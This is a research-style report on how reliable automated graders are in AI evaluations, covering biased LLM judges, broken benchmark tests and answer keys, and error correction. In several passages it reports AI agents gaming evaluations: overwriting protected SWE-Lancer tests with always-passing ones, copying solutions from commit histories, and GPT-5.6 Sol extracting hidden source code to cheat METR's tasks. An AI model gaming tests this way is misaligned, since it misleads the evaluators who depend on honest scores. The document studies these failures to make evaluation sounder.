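*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, so a judge from another company can still be biased. The paper's similarity measure, CAPA, uses the same formula as kappa, but defines expected agreement as how often two models would choose the same option if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. If they actually choose the same option 80% of the time, CAPA is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

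Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Across all models, the correlation between similarity to the judge and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because better models are also more similar to good judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

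These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but it plausibly could, because a judge without an answer key will probably accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. If this is the cause, giving the judge a correct reference solution should reduce the problem.

Shared errors also weaken the case for panels of judges. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

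effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation brings the effective number closer to 1/ρ, so even a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

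The nine judges were all right on 29% of the items and all wrong on 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. A unanimous verdict could have been wrong up to 15% of the time (5.1 out of 34.1), though it is still more dependable than a divided one. In the RAND tests on AgentHarm, the best panel of three judges was 90.6% accurate, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone.

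Stronger models may not solve this problem. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, so the trend may have changed. An evaluator who wants to use a panel can measure this overlap by having every candidate judge grade the same labelled sample and counting the answers they all misgrade.

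## Checking unit tests and answer keys

Grading programs are rarely unstable in the way judges are, but they still produce errors, and a faulty test or answer key can affect every system that attempts the task.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of programming ability. Its tasks come from problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs two sets of tests that were hidden from the model. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch broke nothing else.

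The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The research institute Epoch AI was later confident that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found more. It covered 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82:

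- In 49 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One task concerned a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task came from a fix that resolved three separate issues in a maths library. The description covers one of them and the tests cover all three.
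- The other 7 problems had various other faults.

The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. The 59.4% fault rate cannot be applied to those problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems because models often failed them, and unfair tests are one reason models fail.

If no model could solve the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly when the project introduced it. The model had probably seen the project's later code or release notes in training. A test that rejects most honest solutions can therefore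 reward memorisation.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both figures leave out any broken tasks it missed.

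The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks, or about 587 passes. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. For about 69 tasks, the engineers most often chose the fault that the tests checked too little, which could let an incomplete fix pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults, where a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

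### Tests that accept wrong work

People notice when a test rejects good work, because someone whose system fails has a reason to complain, but few people investigate a pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which wrong patches passed the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Correcting for this changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard, where many systems had similar scores.

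Their own examples are more extreme. In τ-bench, agents handle requests from airline or shop customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the grader checks only that the agent left the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could score 100% by replacing every test with one that always passes. KernelBench checks code for graphics processors on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers and not the size or memory layout of the data. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

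Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. Task validity means an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent succeeded. The third part covers reporting, including whether developers disclose known flaws and estimate their effect.

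The items on outcome validity depend on how the program grades:

- If it searches a reply for the right answer, it should accept equivalent wording, notice a "not", and fail a reply that lists every possible answer.
- If it runs tests on code, a person should have checked the tests, and the developers should measure how much of the code the tests exercise.
- If it inspects the final state of a database or website, it should accept every state that a successful agent could leave behind. It should also check that the agent changed nothing else.

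Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten. They gave one point for each item a benchmark satisfied, which makes the totals hard to interpret. SWE-Lancer loses one point for failing to protect its test files, but that failure makes every score on the benchmark suspect.

The checklist was more useful for repairing a benchmark. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. One of the attacks sends a database a SLEEP command to make it pause. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, where it appears whether or not the command ran. This inflated agents' measured performance by 32.5%.

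### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath consists of very difficult maths problems written and vetted by mathematicians. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. The answer is either right or wrong, so there is little room for dispute as long as the problem and its answer key are correct.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Errors were about as common in the main set (128 of 300 problems) as in the set of hardest problems (19 of 50).

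Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. One would expect both results from wrong answer keys. Few models will give the same wrong answer as the key, so an error mostly lowers the scores of models that solved the problem, and lowers them equally. The old version was probably not very misleading for comparing models, but it understated how much difficult mathematics AI could do.

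### Passing the tests and being usable

A test can also be correct but check less than the user cares about. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined this in March with four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench Verified projects and reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They weren't told which patches came from people.

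The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores averaged 24 points lower than under automated grading. METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rate in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

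How much of the gap is grader error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests should have caught those. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Passing those is a grader error only if the score is read as the share of patches a project could use. The models also had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

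An earlier comparison with larger tasks had a similar result. METR (2025) reviewed 15 patches by an AI agent and judged none ready to use. The patches that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of human work on average.

METR also looked for the opposite error and found that the tests had rejected valid patches on only 1 of 27 issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which measured whether a test could reject a working solution, not whether it had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. Even an unfair test may have rejected only bad patches. METR's 27 issues also weren't a random sample, and with so few, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

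### When the rules leave cheating open

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 honestly, fails 30 and passes 20 by reading the hidden tests. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator discards the 20 attempts. Even if the tests and answer key are perfect, the score depends on the rule for counting cheating, which many benchmarks don't state.

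METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

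| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest of the three figures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

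Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeds by permitted means, but it underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets past the grader. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat more when a task is hard. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

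METR's usual rule seems the best default, provided the task tells the model what it may not do. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. All three results also depend on how much cheating the evaluators detect, because an undetected exploit counts as an honest success under every rule.

### How to audit a program or a key

These cases suggest the following procedure:

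1. Write down what counts as success and which methods are off limits, and put both in the task description.
2. Run the grader on a known correct solution, which should pass. Then run it on an agent that does nothing and on one that lists every possible answer. Both should fail.
3. Draw one random sample from the attempts that passed and another from those that failed, using several different systems.
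4. Have experts regrade both samples without seeing the program's verdict. They should work from the task description and form a view before they look at the reference solution.
5. Where the experts and the program disagree, find out whether the fault lies in the task, the test, the key or the experts' own marking.
6. Repair or remove the faulty tasks, then regrade all the systems.

Sampling passes as well as failures makes a large difference to the corrected score. Suppose a test program gave the same verdicts as the judge in the 200-answer example, with 120 passes, of which 30 are wrong, and 80 failures, of which 10 are wrong. Experts who regrade 40 of each can expect to find 10 wrong passes and 5 wrong failures. Scaling these counts up to all 120 passes and 80 failures gives the correct totals of 30 and 10. If the experts had regraded only failures, they would have raised the reported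 score from 60% to 65%, when the true score is 50%.

Even if experts find no mistakes in a sample of 40 passes, up to about 7% of all passes could still be wrong.

Tracing a fault to its source matters because the repairs differ:

| Source of the fault | Example | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description omits a requirement | Three issues tested, one described | Rejects correct work | Complete the description or drop the extra tests |
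| Test demands one implementation | `get_annotation` | Rejects correct work | Test what the code does |
| Test checks too little | KernelBench | Accepts wrong work | Add more varied inputs |
| Key or problem is wrong | FrontierMath | Mostly rejects correct work | Correct it, or remove the problem |
| Agent can reach the tests | SWE-Lancer | Accepts wrong work | Keep the tests out of its reach |
| Environment has changed | OSWorld | Rejects correct work | Freeze the environment |

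OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, relied on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. That is the largest drop 13 broken tasks could cause, so the estimate assumes the agent would otherwise have solved all of them.

AI models can make an audit cheaper, but a person should make the final judgment. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers found more faults than the AI-assisted review did, particularly tests that checked too little. They also saw the AI analysis before they settled on their labels, so the two reviews were not fully independent. An easy way to find possible errors in an answer key is to look for problems where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. An expert still has to determine which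 answer is right, since models often share mistakes.

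## Reporting reliability task by task

The judge in the 200-answer example agrees with the experts on 80% of the answers, but this is an average across all the kinds of answer in the sample. Suppose the sample contains 80 answers to short factual questions, 80 summaries and 40 mathematical proofs, and that half of the answers on each task are correct.

| Task | Answers | Judge matches experts | Raw agreement | 95% interval |
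|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 80 | 72 | 90% | 81% to 95% |
| Summaries | 80 | 66 | 82.5% | 73% to 89% |
| Proofs | 40 | 22 | 55% | 40% to 69% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Because half of the proofs are correct, a judge that graded them without reading them would match about half of the labels, whatever share it passed. The interval for proofs includes 50%, so the judge may be doing no better than chance on them, which the pooled 80% does not show.

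The pooled figure also holds only for the sample's mix of tasks. If proofs made up 60% of the answers in actual use and the other two tasks 20% each, the same judge would match the experts on only 67.5% of answers.

The intervals come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If the judge matches a share p of n labels, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

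For the proofs, the midpoint is (0.55 + 0.048) / 1.096 = 0.546 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0062 + 0.0006) / 1.096 = 0.147, which gives 0.40 to 0.69. The better-known formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives nearly the same result here, but it is inaccurate when a judge makes few or no mistakes, which is common on small tasks. If a judge matches 20 out of 20 labels, the better-known formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%.

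An evaluator would need about 380 labelled proofs to distinguish 55% agreement from 50%, which is rarely worth the expense. The first 40 labels already show that agreement on proofs is probably below 70%, which is too low for most uses.

### Steadying the figures for small tasks

Splitting a sample by task can also make a judge look bad on some tasks by chance. If a judge is right 80% of the time on every task, and its results are split into 20 tasks with 40 labels each, there is a 59% chance that at least one task will show agreement of 67.5% or less. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in the example above, because a judge equally good at all three tasks would produce differences that large in fewer than one in 10,000 samples.

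A hierarchical model reduces this problem by assuming that a judge's results on different tasks are related. It pulls each task's figure towards the average over all tasks, and pulls hardest where there are few labels. In a simplified form,

estimate = w × (the task's own agreement) + (1 − w) × (average over tasks), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the task's own figure, which is 7.9 points for the proofs, and τ is the standard deviation of the judge's true agreement from task to task. If τ is small, the tasks are much alike and an unusual result is probably noise. If τ is large, each task has to speak for itself. The estimate for proofs depends heavily on it:

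| τ | Weight on the 40 proofs | Average over tasks | Estimate for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.29 | 81% | 73% |
| 10 points | 0.62 | 78% | 64% |
| 20 points | 0.87 | 77% | 58% |

A full model estimates τ from the data and works with log-odds, so no estimate can exceed 100%. But three tasks give very little information about how much tasks vary in general, so τ would largely be a guess here. With 20 tasks the estimate is much better.

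The model also assumes that the evaluator has no reason to expect one task to differ from the others. That is doubtful here, because a long proof is harder to check than a date or a name. Pulling the figure for proofs up towards the other two may hide a real weakness. An evaluator who knows of such a difference can add it to the model, for example as a term for whether the judge had a reference solution. In any case, the raw counts should appear beside the model's estimates so readers can see how far the model moved each figure.

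In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a report on models of this family. NIST's summary, *New Report*, says that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages but need more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check. NIST applied them only to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks, but one finding is relevant to graders too. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On one set they tended to get the same questions right or wrong every time, while on the other their answers to a given question varied more. A judge's 55% on proofs could come from proofs that it always misjudges or from verdicts that change between runs, and majority voting helps only when the verdicts change.

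### Why reliability varies

The largest collection of evidence on this comes from Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* They had 11 models repeat the human labelling of 20 datasets, with over 70,000 items in total. Their collection is called JUDGE-BENCH and is unrelated to JudgeBench. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, κ ranged from −0.24 to 0.84 depending on the dataset. Some of the datasets also come with an estimate of how well a single person agrees with the combined human label:

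| Dataset | κ, GPT-4o | κ, single person |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning (Inferential strategies) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Conversation (Topical Chat) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-990) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, since each person's label also counts towards the combined label. Still, task difficulty explains only part of the variation, because people agreed perfectly on the reasoning dataset, where GPT-4o did only moderately well.

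On the chatbot safety dataset DICES-990, κ was negative for all six models that gave valid verdicts at least 98% of the time overall. This is strange, because a negative κ means they agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. The models may have interpreted the question differently from the annotators, or a label may have been reversed. Four newer models later passed Omar and colleagues' test on a related dataset, DICES-350, so some language models can do this task.

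Refusals also make the safety results harder to interpret. When a model gave no valid verdict, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random label, which pulls κ towards 0. On questions about medical safety, many models gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and κ was close to 0 for all six models. These models may have judged poorly or declined to judge, and readers can't tell which without a separate figure for coverage.

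Two other patterns held for all the models. On graded ratings, their scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. The models also agreed with people more closely on text written by people than on text written by machines, but the two groups of datasets differ in other ways, so who wrote the text may not be the cause. *BenGER* found the same pattern for legal answers. This is a problem for evaluating language models, because the text being graded is machine-written.

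A judge's rank can also change from one benchmark to another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people recorded preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. The 15-place drop somewhat overstates the change, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are less than one point of κ apart on average and small errors can reorder them. Comparing Llama's κ with Claude Sonnet 4.6's shows the change more clearly. Llama was close to Claude on MT-Bench (0.465 against 0.484) but far below it on JudgeBench (0.283 against 0.782), so someone choosing between them based on MT-Bench alone would have seen almost no difference.

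Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one that records preferences and one that records correctness. This helps to shortlist judges, but the answers in both benchmarks may differ from those the judge will grade.

#### Systems of similar quality

A judge that reliably tells a weak system from a strong one may be nearly useless for comparing two good ones. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that every judge it tested had a low correlation with people when the systems being compared performed similarly. Published tests of judges usually cover systems of widely varying quality, while a developer typically wants to know whether this week's version is slightly better than last week's.

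The range of scores among the tested systems strongly affects the correlation. Suppose a judge's errors shift each system's average score randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The judge will rank two systems correctly almost every time if they are 20 points apart, but only 59% of the time if they are 1 point apart. A test on systems spread over 60 points would still give a correlation close to 1, despite the judge's poor accuracy on close pairs.

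Xu and colleagues also examined evaluations in which the judge compares every system with one fixed reference model. These evaluations ranked systems well only within a certain range of ability, even when the overall correlation was high. This is probably because systems far better than the reference win nearly every comparison and systems far worse lose nearly every one, so the systems in each group get similar scores.

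#### The grading scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models to rate the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

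The paper's title recommends the 0–5 scale, but the evidence for it is weak. Its lead over 0–100 is small for a sample of 150 items, and the best scale was 0–10 on MT-Bench and 0–100 on a benchmark of sentence similarity. The finding that a judge's scores change with the scale is better supported, since the models rated all 5,497 items in the six benchmarks for that comparison. On sentence similarity, a model's scores on the three scales agreed closely once converted to the same range, with an average agreement of 0.94. On MT-Bench, the average was 0.74, and for the small model Mistral 7B it was 0.48. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1.

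The more important result for reporting is what Li and colleagues call the "reliability illusion". The six models agreed with one another almost perfectly over all the items, with an intraclass correlation of 0.944 on the 0–5 scale. The figures for single benchmarks were very different:

| Benchmark | Agreement among models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.969 | 0.978 |
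| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.632 | 0.899 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.573 | 0.930 |

These figures measure the reliability of a panel's average rating, which favours the human panel because it had twelve members. A panel of six people would reach about 0.87 on the summaries, still far above the models.

Pooling tasks raises the coefficient because the intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than the raters. If the items within a task and the raters' disagreement each have a variance of 1, the coefficient for a single rater is 0.5. Adding an equal number of items from another task with the same variances but an average score 4 points higher raises the variance between items from 1 to 5. The coefficient then becomes 5/6, or 0.83, even though the raters disagree as much as before.

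A low coefficient doesn't always indicate large errors. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average score was about half a point away from the human average for both sentence similarity and summaries. Yet the coefficient for agreement between models and people was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.582 for summaries. The summaries were probably closer to each other in quality, so an error of half a point was enough to change their ranking. Evaluators who use graded scores should therefore report both the average error in points and a coefficient for each task.

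#### Questions the judge can't answer

Reliability can also vary within a task, depending on whether the judge can answer the question itself. In Zheng and colleagues' small test with maths problems, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had a solution to compare them with. An evaluator can check for this weakness by first having the judge answer every question in the labelled sample, then reporting agreement separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong. If agreement is much lower on the questions it got wrong, the judge needs reference solutions for that task, or a person should do the grading.

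### What to report for each task

Raw agreement on a task doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes there. In the 200-answer example, the judge fails 10 correct answers and passes 30 incorrect ones. Suppose these errors are spread over the tasks as in the table below, which is also a suitable form for publishing the results:

| | Factual questions | Summaries | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Model version, prompt 3, rubric 2 | Same | Same |
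| Labels (correct + incorrect) | 40 + 40 | 40 + 40 | 20 + 20 |
| Correct answers failed | 2: 5% (1% to 17%) | 4: 10% (4% to 23%) | 4: 20% (8% to 42%) |
| Incorrect answers passed | 6: 15% (7% to 29%) | 10: 25% (14% to 40%) | 14: 70% (48% to 85%) |
| Agreement between two experts | 92% | 79% | 75% |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Date of the test | August 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 |

The judge is too lenient on proofs. It passes 80% of the correct ones and 70% of the incorrect ones, so a pass is very weak evidence that a proof is correct. Youden's J is 0.10 for proofs, 0.65 for summaries and 0.80 for factual questions.

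The intervals are wide because each error rate is estimated from only half of a task's labels. An evaluator who wants more precise estimates for an uncommon task has to label extra answers from it, then weight the tasks in any overall figure to account for the extra labels.

The human ceiling is the agreement between two experts. Experts find proofs harder to judge than factual questions, so some of the judge's apparent errors on proofs may be errors in the labels. The table includes coverage because abstaining can make a judge look more reliable than it is.

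"Model version" should give the exact name of the dated release, the provider and the settings. The prompt and rubric should be published or at least numbered. Naming the systems that wrote the answers also helps, since a judge tested on weak systems' answers may do worse on those from strong ones. The table is small, and a reader who cares only about summaries can ignore the other columns.

### When to test again

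The figures describe one judge marking one population of answers, so they lapse when either changes. The kind of change determines whether the evaluator needs new human labels:

| What changed | Why the old figures may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or its provider | The same prompt may produce different verdicts | Rerun the judge on the old labelled sample |
| The prompt, rubric or scale | The judge may apply other standards | Rerun it, and relabel if the criteria themselves changed |
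| The systems or tasks being graded | The answers may contain mistakes that the sample lacks | Label new answers |
| Developers train a system against the judge | The system may learn which wrong answers pass | Label new answers, mainly ones that passed |

Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes silently update the models they host, which may include the judge. They ran all their tests within five weeks, so they can't say how quickly a judge drifts. One safeguard is to rerun the judge on a fixed set of answers every month and compare its verdicts with the stored ones. If the judge normally changes 10 of 200 verdicts when it sees the same answers again, chance alone would produce 17 or more changes only about one time in 40, so a result like that is a reason to repeat the full test. The monthly check needs no new labels, but it can't detect changes in the systems being graded.

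Training against the judge is the most dangerous of the four changes because it raises the score while making the judge less reliable. On the proofs in the example, the judge passes 16 of the 20 correct answers and 14 of the 20 incorrect ones, so the system's score is 75%. If training teaches the system to write only the kind of incorrect proof that this judge passes, the score rises to 90% even though the system writes no more correct proofs than before. Rerunning the judge on the old sample would not detect this, because that sample contains none of the new proofs.

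### What official guidance asks

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The guide covers setting objectives, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. International guidance published in July still cited the initial draft.

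The most useful suggestion for assessing graders in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". If an evaluator publishes each verdict with its task and human label, readers can compute the grader's reliability by task themselves.

The Princeton researchers ask NIST to add a warning about faulty grading. When they tested whether AI agents know how likely they are to succeed, grading errors in τ-bench made agents look overconfident, because an agent that solved a task and was rightly sure of it could be marked wrong. On a subset of tasks without the known grading errors, the measures of self-knowledge improved for almost every agent. The researchers conclude that grading errors can distort these measures more than accuracy.

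The July document comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is more specific about judges. It asks evaluators to:

- decide explicitly whether to automate the grading at all, and weigh a language model against a rule-based grader
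- validate the judge against human judgements on a representative sample
- check the grader for bias and calibration
- apply the same criteria, rubrics and graders to all the systems they compare
- keep the judge's logs, and record model versions, providers, prompts and scoring settings

It also suggests using several judges or rubrics and measuring how well they agree. When a language model searches transcripts for signs of cheating, its findings need to be validated against human labels, like any other judge's verdicts.

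These are sensible requirements, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still publish only the pooled 80%. The document sets no minimum number of labels or level of agreement, and it doesn't require separate error rates or results by task. A representative sample can still contain too few proofs to show that the judge can't grade them. Using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the judge may be more lenient towards models that make the same mistakes it does. These gaps are partly due to the document's scope, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results.

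A third document, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, is a standard for what AI companies report about their evaluations when they publish new models. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard asks companies to disclose what an evaluation tests, how they conducted it and how the results informed decisions. An account of the grading belongs in the description of how the evaluation was conducted.

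Disclosure of this kind varies even among companies that publish a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Each contained useful details that the other two left out.

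## Correcting a benchmark score for grader error

Evaluators can use a judge's error rates and the share of answers it passed to estimate the share that were truly correct.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Some passes are correct answers that the judge recognised, and the rest are incorrect answers that it let through. If θ is the share of answers that are truly correct, the expected pass rate p is

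p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The judge in the 200-answer example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. If it grades 1,000 new answers and passes 600, the system's accuracy is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 50%. At that accuracy, the judge would pass 450 of the 500 correct answers and 150 of the 500 incorrect ones, for a total of 600.

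The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to judges and show when the raw score is too high or too low. With this judge, a system that gets everything wrong scores 30%, and a perfect system scores 90%. The raw score is therefore too high for systems below 75% accuracy and too low for systems above it. It also understates differences between systems, because a gain of 10 points in accuracy adds only 6 points to the score.

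The formula sometimes gives impossible results. If the judge passed only 25% of the answers, the estimate would be −8%. Evaluators normally report such a value as 0, but it may mean the judge's error rates are different on the new answers.

For graded scores, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. In their simulation, a judge that overused the middle grades gave "weak accept" to about 312 of 1,000 items when 250 deserved it, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. A six-grade scale needs a 36-entry table, so rare grades require many more labels.

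### How uncertain the corrected score is

An evaluator who treats the 600 passes as exact would report 60% ± 3 points, an interval that does not come near the true 50%. The corrected score has a wider interval because the error rates are estimates too. If n is the number of graded answers, and people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers to measure the judge, the variance is approximately

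[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. With 100 labels of each kind, the three terms are 0.00024 for the test answers, 0.000525 for the specificity and 0.000225 for the sensitivity. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a standard error of 5.2 points, so the result is 50% ± 10 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small-sample adjustment that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which gives 39% to 60%.

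They tested this interval in simulations of a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. It contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at the few accuracy levels where the raw score is nearly right.

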